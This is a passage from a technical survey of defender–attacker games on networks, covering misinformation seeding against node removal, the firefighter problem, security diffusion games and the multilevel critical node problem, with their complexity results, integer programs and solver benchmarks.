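Tanınmış, Aras and colleagues (2020), in *Minimizing the misinformation spread in social networks*, study the harder case in which the defender protects a fixed number of nodes and the seeder then starts a linear threshold cascade among the others. Protecting a node means removing it from the network. The thesis by Tanınmış Ersüs gives the full model and shows that the obvious defence, protecting the nodes that the seeder would most like to use, can be poor. In a seven-node example with fixed thresholds, protecting the two such nodes leaves four infected, whereas protecting the best pair leaves two.

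The model replaces the expected spread with an average over sampled scenarios, each with its live edges fixed in advance. Finding the seeder's best response to a given defence over these scenarios is then an integer program.

A seed set chosen to do well on 50 scenarios will usually do better on them than on new ones. The method therefore draws 20 separate samples of 50 scenarios and finds the best seed set for each. The average of these 20 results tends to overestimate the seeder's true maximum. The method then compares the 20 seed sets on 2,000 new scenarios and tests the best one on another 10,000. This tends to give an underestimate, because a better seed set may exist. In the thesis, the two estimates differed by about 1.1 per cent on average.

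A program that maximises the spread can overcount infections if it uses random thresholds instead of live edges, though drawing thresholds would seem simpler. If two nodes have edges to each other, the program can count each as infected because of the other, even though no seed reaches either.

Finding the best removals is still difficult. A greedy choice of removals has no guarantee, as in the known-seed problem, but on 30 networks of 20 to 40 nodes its spread averaged only 0.93 per cent above the best value found by trying every defence. A tabu search, which swaps one protected node at a time and never returns to an earlier set, matched the best value on all 30 networks. Trying every defence took five to six hours on average for 40 nodes and three removals.

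On parts of a co-authorship network of physicists, the greedy method took almost a week for 300 nodes and didn't finish within a week for 350. The tabu search produced defences for up to 500 nodes in a day, though nobody knows how close those defences are to optimal.

Both methods did much better than simple rankings. Protecting the nodes with the most links left a spread about 24 per cent higher than the greedy method did. The spread was 37 per cent higher with PageRank, which did worse than picking nodes at random (32 per cent). Most of the test networks were Watts–Strogatz graphs, which have few hubs to protect, so this doesn't contradict the good results of such rankings on Barabási–Albert graphs.

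### The improved x-space algorithm

*Improved x-space algorithm for min-max bilevel problems with an application to misinformation* (Tanınmış, Aras and Altınel, 2022) adapts a method by Tang, Richard and Smith to find an exact solution. The original method collects samples from the set of the follower's possible decisions, which its inventors called the x-space, and dualises an approximation of the follower's problem. The improved version does not use the dual.

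The method keeps a list of the seeder's attacks and, for each one, every node that the attack infects in at least one scenario. A defence blocks an attack if it removes any of those nodes. If it removes none, the same seeds do at least as much damage as before, because every route the infection used is intact.

In each round, the algorithm looks for a defence that blocks all recorded attacks. It tries a greedy method first and uses an integer program only if that fails. It then computes the seeder's best response to that defence and adds it to the record. The algorithm stops when no defence can block every recorded attack. The best defence found so far is then optimal, because any defence would leave some recorded attack at full strength, and every recorded attack does at least as much damage as the seeder can do against that best defence.

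On the eleven-node network, the first attack infects the six linked nodes. After the defender removes one of them, the seeder can start from the star's centre and infect all five of the star's nodes. No single removal affects both groups, so the algorithm stops with a worst case of 5 infected nodes.

This method assigns zero damage to a blocked attack, even if the removal saved only one node. This keeps the bound valid for node removal but makes it loose. If an attack infects every unprotected node in at least one scenario, recording it rules out only the defence that prompted it. In the worst case, the algorithm therefore has to try the defences one at a time.

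The thesis by Tanınmış Ersüs reports results for networks of 20 to 40 nodes, with three removals and three seeds. The improved algorithm solved every instance with up to 35 nodes within an hour. With 40 nodes, it solved 39 of 40 instances using one commercial solver and 29 using another, compared with 9 and 10 for the original version. A general two-level solver failed on 15 of the 40 instances even with 20 nodes. But on a knapsack problem in which the leader forbids items the follower wants to pack, the general solver solved all 150 instances, while the improved x-space algorithm left at least 59 unsolved.

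These sizes are small, since a 40-node network has only 9,880 possible sets of three removals. The answers are also exact only for the sampled scenarios, and a different sample might favour a different defence.

### When the seeder moves first

*Influence Maximization With Deactivation In Social Networks* (Tanınmış, Aras and Altınel, 2019) studies a related model with a similar name but the opposite order of play, in which the seeder moves first. The blocker sees the chosen seeds and deactivates some of them within a budget, and a linear threshold cascade then spreads from the remaining seeds. Because the blocker's program minimises the spread, counting a node as infected when the cascade does not reach it cannot improve the objective, so sampled thresholds are safe to use.

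The seeder now has to prepare for losing some seeds. In the three-seed example, {A, B} and {A, C} both score 4 if the defender does nothing. If the defender can deactivate one seed after seeing the choice, it deactivates A in either case. {A, B} then scores 2 and {A, C} scores 1, so the seeder should choose {A, B}. The seeder's score of 2 is one less than when the defender had to forbid a seed in advance.

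## Containing a spread already under way

In the deactivation game, the defender acts once, after the seeder, and the cascade then spreads without further intervention. Real responders usually keep working while an infection spreads. An administrator who finds one compromised machine can go on disconnecting others. The standard model of this continuing response is the firefighter problem, which Bert Hartnell posed in 1995. A fire starts at a known node. In each round the defender protects a fixed number of nodes that are not yet burning, and the fire then spreads to every unprotected neighbour of a burning node. Burnt and protected nodes stay that way, and the process ends when the fire can no longer spread. The defender wants to save as many nodes as possible.

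The model is deterministic, and the defender knows exactly where the fire will spread next. Timing makes the problem hard, because a node the defender leaves for later may have burnt by then.

### Why greedy protection can lose half

Timing matters even on a tree, a network with exactly one route between any two nodes. Protecting a node in a tree also saves every node beyond it, so an obvious plan is to protect, in each round, the node that saves the most.

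Suppose the fire starts at a root with two children, a and b. Node a has a single child c, which has ten descendants, and b has ten children. The defender can protect one node per round.

| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Nodes saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | protect a (saves 12); b burns | protect one child of b (saves 1); the other nine burn | 13 |
| Best | protect b (saves 11); a burns | protect c (saves 11) | 22 |

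The greedy plan protects a first because its branch is larger by one node. But protecting c a round later would still save all of that branch except a itself. It is better to protect b first, because once b burns, its ten children are all exposed at once. With m nodes in place of ten, greedy saves m + 3 nodes and the best plan saves 2m + 2, so for large m greedy saves only about half as much.

On a tree, the greedy strategy always saves at least half as many nodes as the best plan. Hartnell and Li proved this, according to *Firefighting on Trees Beyond Integrality Gaps* (Adjiashvili, Baggio and Zenklusen, 2016). With one protection per round, some best plan protects, in each round t, a node t links from the root. When round t comes, greedy has either already cut off that node's branch or could still protect the node, in which case its own choice saves at least as many new nodes. The branches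 greedy had already cut off contain no more nodes in total than greedy saves, and the same is true of the branches it could still have chosen. The best plan therefore saves at most twice as many nodes as greedy.

### The integer program and its guarantees

On a tree, the defender's whole problem fits into a small integer program. Let x_u be 1 if the defender protects node u at some point, and let |T_u| be the number of nodes in the branch that starts at u, including u. P_v is the path from the root to a leaf v, without the root, and V_ℓ is the set of nodes ℓ links from the root. With B protections per round, the program is

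$$\max_x \sum_{u\ne r} |T_u|\,x_u \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{u\in P_v} x_u\le 1\ \text{ for every leaf } v,\qquad \sum_{u\in V_1\cup\dots\cup V_\ell} x_u\le B\ell\ \text{ for every } \ell,\qquad x_u\in\{0,1\}.$$

The first constraint allows at most one protected node on any path, so no branch counts twice. The second enforces the deadlines. The fire reaches level ℓ in round ℓ, so the defender must protect any chosen nodes up to that level by then, and can protect at most Bℓ nodes in that time. In the example, the best solution sets x_b and x_c to 1, for a value of 11 + 11 = 22.

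Solving the program exactly is hard in general. Finbow, King and colleagues proved in *The firefighter problem for graphs of maximum degree three* (2007) that the firefighter problem is NP-complete even on trees in which no node has more than three links, but solvable in polynomial time if the fire starts at a node with at most two. In a tree, such a root has at most two children, so the defender protects one and the fire spreads to the other, which again has at most two children. Only one new node burns per round, and the defender steers the fire along the shortest route to a node with at most one child, where a single protection stops it. If the root has three children, two of them burn in the first round, and the defender must then contain two fronts with one protection per round.

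The problem is still hard with more firefighters. *The Firefighter Problem* (2013) reports that, for any fixed number b ≥ 2 of protections per round, it is NP-hard on trees where each node has at most b + 3 links.

Relaxing the program to a linear one with fractional x_u gives a better guarantee than greedy's. Cai, Verbin and Yang showed how to turn the fractional solution into a real plan that saves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63 per cent. For one protection per round, they treat the fractions on each level as probabilities and draw at most one node per level. If the fractions on the path to a node add up to y, the chance that every draw misses that path is at most e^(−y). The node therefore survives with probability at least 1 − e^(−y), which is at least (1 − 1/e)y, where y is the node's contribution to the fractional optimum.

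This linear program can't give a better guarantee by itself. *New Integrality Gap Results for the Firefighters Problem on Trees* (Chalermsook and Vaz, 2016) constructs trees on which the best real plan saves barely more than 63 per cent of the fractional optimum. Adjiashvili and colleagues got past this limit by changing the program. They first compress the tree by making the defender hold back the protections of some rounds and use them together later. This lowers the optimum only slightly and leaves a tree whose depth is logarithmic in the number of nodes. They then enumerate possible features of a good plan and add them as constraints, which brings the fractional and real optima close together. For any fixed ε > 0, the resulting approximation scheme finds a plan that saves at least 1 − ε of the optimum in polynomial time, so the problem's NP-completeness on trees is in principle only a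 small obstacle for a defender.

The same paper considers the smallest number of firefighters per round that a defender needs to keep the fire away from every leaf. Even deciding whether one is enough is NP-hard. Adjiashvili and colleagues give a method that uses at most 12 times the minimum, and no efficient method can guarantee a factor below 2 unless P = NP.

### Networks with more than one route

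Very little of this carries over to general networks. Anshelevich, Chakrabarty and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee to come within a factor n^(1−ε) of the best possible number of saved nodes on a network of n nodes, for any ε > 0. Even that guarantee would be nearly useless, since the best plan can't save more than n nodes.

The difference arises because protections have diminishing returns on a tree but, as in the known-seed problem, not where several routes lead to the same nodes.

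The hardness result concerns the worst networks, and some cases are manageable. *Fixed Parameter Tractable Algorithm for Firefighting Problem* (Leung, 2011) gives a method for general networks whose run time grows steeply only with the number of burnt nodes. If some plan can confine the fire to a handful of nodes, a defender can therefore find it even in a large network.

Diminishing returns come back if the protection spreads too. *The Infectious Vaccination Problem* (Enright, Huggan and colleagues, 2026) studies this variant, inspired by research on spreadable rabies vaccines for bats. In each round the vaccine passes to all open neighbours of vaccinated nodes, the defender vaccinates a few more, and then the infection spreads. A node survives exactly when vaccine from some starting point reaches it no later than the infection would have. Each vaccination therefore covers a fixed set of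 nodes, and the total saved, which is the size of the union of these sets, is submodular. Anshelevich and colleagues used submodularity to guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum on any network. On trees the spreading vaccine saves no extra nodes, because protecting a node already saves everything beyond it.

On the infinite square grid, where every node has four neighbours, protecting one node per round never contains a fire, but protecting two always does, a result that Enright and colleagues attribute to Moeller and Wang. *The Stochastic Firefighter Problem* (Tennenholtz, Caramanis and Mannor, 2017) credits Develin and Hartke with proving that the best plan with two protections per round lets 18 nodes burn. If the vaccine itself spreads, vaccinating one node per round contains the infection on the square grid by the end of round 5.

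Develin and Hartke showed that on a grid with d ≥ 3 dimensions, the defender needs 2d − 1 protections per round, one fewer than the number of neighbours each node has. In three dimensions, a defender with five can protect five of the first node's six neighbours, let the sixth burn, and then protect that node's five other neighbours, so the fire ends with two nodes burnt. With four, the defender can't contain the fire over any number of rounds, whereas on the square grid two firefighters can surround it after several rounds.

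### Random and adversarial starting points

All these results take the starting node as given. Researchers often average over starting nodes to describe how well a whole network resists fire. *Sparse graphs are not flammable* (Prałat, 2012) defines the surviving rate as the expected share of nodes that k firefighters per round can save when the fire breaks out at a uniformly random node.

He proves that networks with few links have a surviving rate bounded away from zero, however large they are. The threshold for the average number of links per node is

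$$\tau_k = k+2-\frac{1}{k+2}\qquad (k\ge 2).$$

If a network has an average of at most τ_k − ε links per node, its surviving rate exceeds 2ε/(5τ_k). For two firefighters the threshold τ_k is 3.75, so a network with an average of three links per node has a surviving rate above 8 per cent. Prałat also constructs random networks to show that no higher threshold would work.

A defender who does well on average against fires that start at random may still do badly against a seeder, who chooses the starting node. On a 100-node star with one firefighter per round, a fire that starts at a leaf burns only that leaf, because the defender protects the centre. If the fire starts at the centre, the defender can save only one leaf. On a 100-node path, also with one firefighter per round, a fire burns one node if it starts at an end and two if it starts anywhere else.

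| Network | Surviving rate (random start) | Share saved from the worst start |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 98.02% | 1% |
| Path | 98.02% | 98% |

The two surviving rates are equal for any number of nodes from three upwards. The networks are therefore equally safe against accidental fires, but a seeder who can choose the starting point destroys almost the entire star. Surviving rate is thus a poor guide to the damage from a deliberate attack when some starting points are much worse than the rest. The defender of the star would do better to protect its centre in advance. *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem* (Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins, 2020) studies a game that combines such prevention with later protection.

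### Random spread

Tennenholtz and colleagues model the spread as random. In each round, every infected node infects each healthy neighbour with probability p, so a healthy node with m infected neighbours stays healthy that round with probability (1 − p)^m. The independent cascade model gives an infected node only one chance to infect each neighbour, but here the chance recurs every round. Any node that stays exposed to an infected neighbour will therefore eventually catch the infection, and p affects only how long that takes.

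Some containment policies protect only neighbours of infected nodes. One such policy, which is quick to compute, always chooses the protections that leave the fewest links between infected and healthy nodes. The best policy that protects only neighbours is optimal among all policies on regular trees, where every node has the same number of links, and on any finite network if the infection is slow enough.

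Protecting only nodes next to the infection can fail badly when the infection is fast. In one example, infection is certain, the defender protects one node per round, and the only way into a large region is through two nodes some distance ahead of the infection. A defender who protects those two in the first two rounds loses 4 nodes, whereas one who protects only next to the infection reaches them too late and loses nearly everything. Reacting locally therefore works well against slow infections, but containing a fast one requires falling back to a bottleneck and giving up the nodes in front of it.

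The defender can also vary the number of protections per round. On two real networks, Tennenholtz and colleagues contained the infection better by adjusting this number to the infection's estimated local growth than by using the same total at a constant rate.

### Late and missing information

So far the defender has seen each node as soon as it caught fire. In the tree with children a and b, a delay of one round reduces the number of nodes saved from 22 to 11. If the defender learns of the fire only after both children have burnt, protecting c still saves 11 nodes, but the ten children of b are lost.

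Real firefighting has such delays. *Orienteering problem with time-windows and updating delay* (2022) models commanders who can't respond to a new fire until a reconnaissance team has assessed it, and who must reach it before it gets out of control. But the problem it addresses is routing crews between separate fires, and it doesn't model spread along the links of a network.

The defender may instead be uncertain about future resources. In *Online Firefighting on Grids* (2019), Demange, Ellison and Gentilini let an adversary reveal in each round how many firefighters are available. On the square grid, the 4N nodes exactly N steps from the start form a ring. A defender who knows in advance that at least 4N firefighters will arrive by round N can place them on this ring and complete it in time. Without this knowledge, the defender has to guess the right distance, and the adversary can cut off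 the supply just before a ring is complete, wasting the firefighters already placed on it.

At the extreme, the defender doesn't know where the fire is at all. *Complexity of Firefighting on Graphs* (Althoetmar, Schade and Schürenberg, 2025) studies a game in which every node burns at the start. In each round, the defender extinguishes up to k nodes, then the fire spreads from those still burning. Extinguished nodes can catch fire again. This is equivalent to hunting an invisible fugitive who may move to a neighbouring node or stay put in each round, where a node is "burning" if the fugitive could be there.

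On a path, two firefighters are enough to put out the fire. They extinguish nodes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, and so on. After the first step, the lower-numbered node in each pair has reignited, and they put it out before the fire can spread back further. One firefighter can't clear two linked nodes, because whichever is still burning reignites the other. Complete binary trees can require arbitrarily many firefighters.

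Deciding whether k firefighters are enough is PSPACE-complete, according to *PSPACE-completeness of the Hunters and Rabbit game* (2026). PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and most computer scientists expect it to be strictly harder than NP. The defender here may have to return to the same nodes repeatedly, unlike in the ordinary firefighter problem, where plans are short because the defender never protects a node twice.

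### When the attacker chooses every step

In all the games above, the attacker cannot control the spread once it has started, but some attackers direct it throughout. For example, a criminal group that recruits through its members' friends decides whom to approach next, as does a firm that poaches a rival's customers one by one.

In the Stackelberg game of *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi, 2018), the defender first divides a total amount Φ of security resources among the nodes in any proportions. The attacker sees the distribution, picks a seed and then captures further nodes one at a time, each next to a node it already holds. The attack ends at a time limit T, when the defender discovers it. The attacker's payoff is the number of nodes captured by then, and the game is zero-sum.

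Let d(v) be the number of links of node v and φ(v) its security resources. The time needed to capture v is

$$\tau(v)=\frac{d(v)+\phi(v)}{\text{number of captured neighbours of } v},$$

except that for the seed the denominator is 1. Each captured friend makes a person easier to win over, and a person with many friends is harder to win over with just one of them.

In an example with nine nodes, the attacker first captures a node with three links and one unit of resources, which takes 3 + 1 = 4 units of time. The next three nodes each have one captured neighbour and take 5 + 3 = 8, 1 + 4 = 5 and 4 + 3 = 7. The fifth has two links and two units of resources, but it takes only (2 + 2)/2 = 2 because both its neighbours are already captured. The attacker holds five nodes at time 26.

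Both players' best strategies are easy to compute in a clique, where every node is linked to every other. The attacker captures nodes in order of increasing protection, and the defender distributes resources evenly. An uneven distribution can't help the defender. Capturing the nodes in random order would take the same time on average as under an even distribution, and the attacker's best order is at least as quick. In a clique of five nodes with Φ = 10 and T = 14, an even distribution limits the attacker to two captures. If the defender puts all ten units on one node, the attacker captures the other four by about time 11.3.

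In a star the defender should often do the opposite. The attacker has to take the centre first or second, since every route passes through it. If the defender has enough resources to prevent even a first capture before T, the best plan equalises the capture times, or at least those of the leaves. Otherwise the defender should put all the resources in the centre, where they delay every attack that goes beyond one node, whereas resources on a leaf matter only if the attacker chooses that leaf.

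For trees, Waniek and colleagues give an efficient method for the attacker. Every node after the seed has exactly one captured neighbour when it is captured, so its capture time doesn't depend on the order of capture. The attacker just needs to find the largest connected group of nodes whose times fit within the limit, and can build it up from the leaves.

In general networks the order matters, and finding the best attack is NP-complete even when the seed is fixed. The proof encodes a covering problem, which is to choose a few three-element sets that together contain every element. Each set becomes a slow node next to the seed. Each element corresponds to a large group of quick nodes, which the attacker can reach only through a set containing that element. The attacker has time to capture only a few of the set nodes, so capturing the required number of nodes means solving the covering problem.

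This also makes it hard for the defender to compare distributions of resources. If the attacker has only a short list of possible sequences, a mixed-integer program can find the best distribution against that list. Otherwise, Waniek and colleagues compared rules of thumb. They gave the defender ten units of resources per node and set the time limit equal to the number of nodes. On networks of 80 nodes, they could compute the best attack exactly.

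Equalising the capture times, which is optimal in some earlier models with random contagion, usually did considerably worse than giving every node the same resources. Well-connected nodes are naturally harder to capture, an advantage that equal resources preserve and equal capture times remove. Rules based on the Shapley value, which scores a node by its average contribution to all the groups it could join, were often among the best.

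On networks of 1,000 nodes, concentrating on the nodes with the most links was the best rule for trees and for networks with large hubs, but other rules did better on small-world networks, which were also the easiest to attack. The attacker used only rules of thumb at that size, so a better attack could change the ranking. Waniek and colleagues were able to check this at 80 nodes, where replacing the best rule of thumb with the optimal attack left the ranking almost unchanged.

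## Prevention, attack and response in one game, and how hard it is to solve

On a star, the defender needs to protect the centre before a fire starts, but on a path the defender can wait. A defender who can act both before and after an attack has to choose the early protections with the later ones in mind. Baggio, Carvalho, Lodi and Tramontani formulated this choice as the multilevel critical node problem. The defender first vaccinates up to Ω nodes. The seeder sees which ones and infects up to Φ of the others. The defender then protects up to Λ nodes that the seeder didn't choose, and the infection spreads along every edge except into vaccinated or protected nodes. The defender wants to save as many nodes as possible.

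Vaccination and protection both remove nodes and differ only in timing. The model is simpler than the earlier ones because transmission is certain and the defender places all the late protections at once, before the infection spreads, instead of a few per round as in the firefighter problem.

### The three-level program

Let z_v, y_v and x_v be 1 if node v is vaccinated, seeded or protected, and let α_v be 1 if v is saved in the end. If all nodes cost the same and count the same, the program is

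$$\max_{z}\ \min_{y}\ \max_{x,\alpha}\ \sum_v \alpha_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_v z_v\le\Omega,\quad \sum_v y_v\le\Phi,\quad \sum_v x_v\le\Lambda,$$

$$\alpha_v\le 1+z_v-y_v\ \text{ for every node } v,\qquad \alpha_v\le \alpha_u+x_v+z_v\ \text{ for every edge from } u \text{ to } v,$$

with 0 ≤ α_v ≤ 1 and all the other variables equal to 0 or 1.

The three sums are the budgets. The constraint α_v ≤ 1 + z_v − y_v sets α_v to 0 if the seeder infects an unvaccinated node. If the node is vaccinated, the right-hand side is 1 and the seed has no effect. Protection does not appear in this constraint, so protecting a node that is already a seed achieves nothing.

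The constraint for the edge from u to v ensures that if u is lost (α_u = 0), v is lost too unless the defender has vaccinated or protected it. The program doesn't have to require α_v to be a whole number, because the constraints force it to 0 if an open path leads from a seed to v, and the defender's maximisation raises it to 1 otherwise.

### Keeping a protection in reserve

Suppose a network consists of an 8-node path and a separate 7-node star (a centre with six leaves), and infection can spread in both directions along every edge. The defender vaccinates one node, then the seeder infects one. The table gives the number of infected nodes after the seeder's best attack, first when the defender cannot respond and then when the defender can still protect one node.

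| The defender vaccinates | No late protection | One late protection |
|---|---|---|
| a middle node of the path | 7 | 6 |
| the star's centre | 8 | 4 |
| a leaf of the star | 8 | 5 |

Without a late protection, the defender should vaccinate on the path, because the path is the larger group. With one late protection available, it should vaccinate the star's centre instead, because a late response would be nearly useless on the star. If the centre is unvaccinated, the seeder takes it, and a late protection then saves only one leaf. On the path, a late protection next to the seed cuts off the longer side, so the seeder gets at most 4 of the 8 nodes.

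In this network the reserve is as effective as a second vaccination, since vaccinating both the star's centre and a middle node of the path would also leave 4 nodes infected.

### Three questions of increasing difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by yes-or-no questions, here whether the defender can save at least K nodes. If the seeds are already known, the question is whether some set of at most Λ protections saves that many. Tracing the infection is a quick way to check any proposed set, so the question belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

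If the defender can only vaccinate, the question becomes whether some vaccination plan is good against every attack. Checking a proposed plan then requires ruling out every attack, and there may be too many to list. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂.

With all three stages, the question is whether there is a vaccination such that every attack has a good reply. In symbols, with D, I and P for the vaccinated, seeded and protected nodes,

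$$\exists D\ \ \forall I\ \ \exists P:\quad \text{saved}(D,I,P)\ \ge\ K.$$

Problems of this form make up the class Σ₃. NP, Σ₂ and Σ₃ are successive levels of the polynomial hierarchy, and each level contains the ones below it. Most computer scientists believe that each level is strictly harder than the last, but nobody has proved it. A problem is hard for a level if every problem in that level translates efficiently into it, and complete if it also belongs to that level.

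The form of the question sets only an upper limit on how hard a game can be. If a fast algorithm can find the seeder's best attack, the requirement to consider every attack adds no difficulty, and the problem drops a level in the polynomial hierarchy.

### How hard each stage is

In 2020, Nabli and colleagues classified the full game and the smaller games inside it by how hard they are to solve. In the weighted version, each node has its own costs for vaccination, seeding and protection, and its own value if saved.

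| Stages played | Undirected, unit weights | Directed, unit weights | Weighted, directed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Attack | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Attack, protect | NP-hard | NP-hard | Σ₂-complete |
| Vaccinate, attack | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Vaccinate, attack, protect | NP-hard | Σ₂-hard | Σ₃-complete |

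The only easy case is the attack on an undirected network with unit weights and no late protection. Vaccination splits the network into connected components, and a single seed anywhere in a component infects all of it. The seeder therefore puts one seed in each of the Φ largest components, which can be found in a single pass through the network. The defender must choose Ω removals that make the combined size of the Φ largest remaining components as small as possible. This problem is still NP-complete; it is in NP because a given vaccination can be checked quickly.

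On a directed network, a seed infects every node it can reach, and different seeds can reach some of the same nodes. Suppose a has edges to nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4, b to 1, 2 and 5, and c to 3, 4 and 6. The best single seed is a, which infects 5 nodes including itself. But the best pair is b and c, which infects 8, while a with b or c infects 7. The seeder therefore has to choose seeds jointly, as in the covering problems that made earlier attacks hard to solve.

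The proof that this is NP-complete turns a logical formula into a network. The formula consists of clauses of three terms each, where a term is a variable or its negation, and a clause is true if any of its terms is. Each variable gets two nodes, one for "true" and one for "false", and both lead into the same long path. Each clause gets one node, which the node for any of its terms can infect. The seeder has as many seeds as there are variables, and the paths are so long that missing one is never worthwhile. The seeder therefore has to place one seed per variable, which in effect sets it to true or false. It can infect every clause node only if some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true.

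Vaccinating against this kind of attack is Σ₂-complete. The observed node-removal game under independent cascade is at least as hard, because setting every transmission probability to 1 on a directed network gives exactly this two-stage game.

Weights make the attack hard even on a network with no edges. Each component has a total value and a cheapest node to seed, and the seeder must choose the set of components with the most total value that it can seed within its budget. This is the knapsack problem, one of the easier NP-complete problems because standard methods solve it quickly unless the numbers are huge.

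On undirected networks, the seeder's problem also stops being easy when the defender can protect nodes after the attack. Suppose the defender can protect all but one of the nodes that are not seeds. If one of these nodes has no seed next to it, the defender can leave it unprotected, protect the rest and lose only the seeds. To infect another node, the seeder must therefore place the seeds so that every other node is next to one. This requires finding a small dominating set, which is NP-hard. Nabli and colleagues left open whether attack followed by protection is Σ₂-complete with unit weights.

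Protection against known seeds is NP-complete on general networks, but on trees it can be solved in time that grows at most with the fifth power of the number of nodes. The firefighter problem is NP-complete even on trees, so its difficulty there comes from the deadlines. Protection against known seeds is easier still if infection can only move outwards from the seeds along a directed tree. The defender ranks the nodes directly after the seeds by how many nodes lie beyond them, and protects the Λ nodes with the most.

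### When a hard stage makes the whole game hard

Nabli and colleagues warn that a game can be easier to solve than one of its stages. If the defender always had enough budget to vaccinate every node, the answer to the full game would be obvious, even though finding the best attack on a partly vaccinated directed network would remain NP-complete. Solving the full game means finding the best first move, and that move may prevent the hard positions from arising.

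Hardness carries over when the smaller game is a special case of the larger one. Setting Λ to 0 reduces the three-stage game to vaccination followed by attack, so the full game is at least as hard as that two-stage game. This explains the NP-hard and Σ₂-hard entries in the bottom row of the table. But this argument can't show whether the late protection adds another level of hardness when all weights are equal.

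*On the completeness of several fortification-interdiction games in the Polynomial Hierarchy* settled this in 2024 by proving that the undirected game with unit weights is Σ₃-complete. Replacing each undirected edge with two directed ones extends the result to directed networks, so both entries are Σ₃-complete.

The proof starts from a logical game with three groups of variables, X, Y and Z. One player sets X, an opponent sets Y, and the first player then sets Z to try to make a formula true. Deciding whether the first player can always succeed is Σ₃-complete. In the network, every variable again has a "true" node and a "false" node. The defender should vaccinate one node of each X pair, the seeder should infect one node of each Y pair, and the defender should protect one node of each Z pair.

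The difficulty is to make the players do this. Weights can be chosen so that a node fits within only one stage's budget, but with unit weights every node uses the same amount of budget at every stage. The proof instead attaches large groups of extra nodes to the X nodes, smaller groups to the Y nodes and the smallest to the Z nodes, so that any other use of the budgets loses more than it could gain. For a formula with two variables of each kind and three clauses, the groups have 41, 5 and 4 nodes.

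If both sides play this way, one node of each pair survives, and the surviving nodes together assign a truth value to every variable. Each three-term clause has seven further nodes, one for each combination of truth values that makes it true. Each of these nodes survives only if its three neighbours do, so exactly one of the seven survives if the clause is true and none if it is false. The defender reaches the target number of saved nodes only if every clause is true.

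These networks are far denser than trees. On trees, the weighted game is Σ₃-complete. The last stage of the unit-weight game is easy to solve on trees, so that game can't be Σ₃-complete unless levels of the polynomial hierarchy coincide. Its exact complexity is still open.

An easy last stage has the same effect in other three-stage games. The 2024 paper proves Σ₂-completeness both for protecting parts of a network before an attacker tries to lengthen the shortest path through it and for protecting the lines of a power grid. In both games, the defender's final response can be computed in polynomial time. In a knapsack game where one side forbids items and the other protects them, each extra round of protection or attack moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, however many rounds are added.

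### What this means for a solver

A polynomial-size integer program can express any question in NP. If the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are distinct, no such program can express a Σ₂-complete or Σ₃-complete game in general. Computing the value of even one proposed vaccination requires solving the game of attack and protection that follows it.

Exact methods therefore solve a series of integer programs. The basic method of Baggio and co-authors works like the constraint generation described earlier, but it adds separate variables and constraints for the defender's reply to each attack on the list, and it accounts for the late protection when searching for the seeder's best response.

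The hardness results apply to worst-case networks and to budgets that may grow with the network. If each budget is fixed at three nodes, trying every combination of vaccination, attack and protection takes polynomial time. However, the polynomial has degree nine, and a network of 100 nodes has about 3.2 quadrillion combinations.

### Exact and learned solutions

Nabli and Carvalho (2020), in *Curriculum learning for multilevel budgeted combinatorial problems*, trained a neural network to play the game. They split each stage into moves that each choose a single node, and trained the network from the end of the game backwards. When only one unit of budget remains, a computer can find the exact value of the position by trying every move. Once the network has learned to estimate these values, they use it to judge the outcomes of each move when two units remain, then three, and so on up to the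 full game.

They compared it with Baggio and co-authors' fastest exact method and with a heuristic that solves two separate games. The heuristic first vaccinates as if there were no late protection, then solves attack and protection exactly. Ignoring late protection is the mistake in the path-and-star example, where the heuristic would save 9 nodes instead of 11. The table shows average results for undirected networks with unit weights and budgets of at most three at each stage. The gap is the average difference from the optimal number of saved nodes.

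| Nodes | Exact method (seconds) | Two separate games (seconds) | Gap | Learned player (seconds) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 | 6 | 0.3% | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| 40 | 241 | 13 | 7.6% | 0.9 | 5.0% |
| 60 | 405 | 38 | 7.3% | 1.5 | 4.4% |
| 80 | 636 | 60 | 3.8% | 2.8 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 848 | 207 | 2.7% | 8.7 | 49.6% |

The learned player was on average about 185 times faster than the exact method, excluding training time. On networks of up to 80 nodes, it was also about as accurate as the other heuristic or better. At 100 nodes it failed badly, and although one extreme case among 85 accounts for much of the gap, the gap is still 17.8 per cent without it. The training networks had 20 to 60 nodes, but size alone doesn't explain the failure, because the gaps at 100 nodes were only 1.8 per cent on directed networks and 4.1 per cent on weighted ones.

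Even the small gaps can be misleading because, as Nabli and Carvalho point out, a heuristic's estimate can be too high or too low if the later moves are not optimal. A poor vaccination followed by a poor attack may save about the right number of nodes, but a real seeder who attacks better could do much more damage. The gap of the two-game heuristic is more trustworthy because it comes from an exact solution of the stages after vaccination.

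The method must also evaluate every possible move at each step. In a 100-node network, choosing the first node to vaccinate already requires assessing 100 networks of 99 nodes each.

### A general solver

*A Search-Based Algorithm for Multistage Robust Discrete Linear Optimization and its Implementation* (Hartisch and Lorenz, 2026) presents Yasol, an open-source solver for problems in which a decision-maker and an adversary take turns. Yasol can accept the three-level program almost as written. It searches the tree of possible moves much as a chess program does, skipping branches that can't change the result.

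In the path-and-star network, suppose the solver has found that vaccinating the star's centre limits the damage to 4 nodes. It then tries vaccinating a node of the path instead, and finds that a seed at the star's centre infects at least 6 nodes, whatever the defender protects afterwards. It can reject the path node without examining any other attack. In a tree of 20 yes-or-no decisions, this pruning reduces the number of final positions to examine from about a million to 2,047 in the best case. Yasol also records combinations of decisions that cannot satisfy the constraints, to avoid trying them again, and uses linear programs based on a few sample attacks to bound how much the defender can save.

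Hartisch and Lorenz tested Yasol on 2,297 instances of the multilevel critical node problem, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They ran it on two versions of the model, one that lets the seeder waste a seed on a vaccinated node and one that forbids this. They compared it with EQuIPS, a general solver that builds up a list of possible attacks, and with the basic method of Baggio and co-authors.

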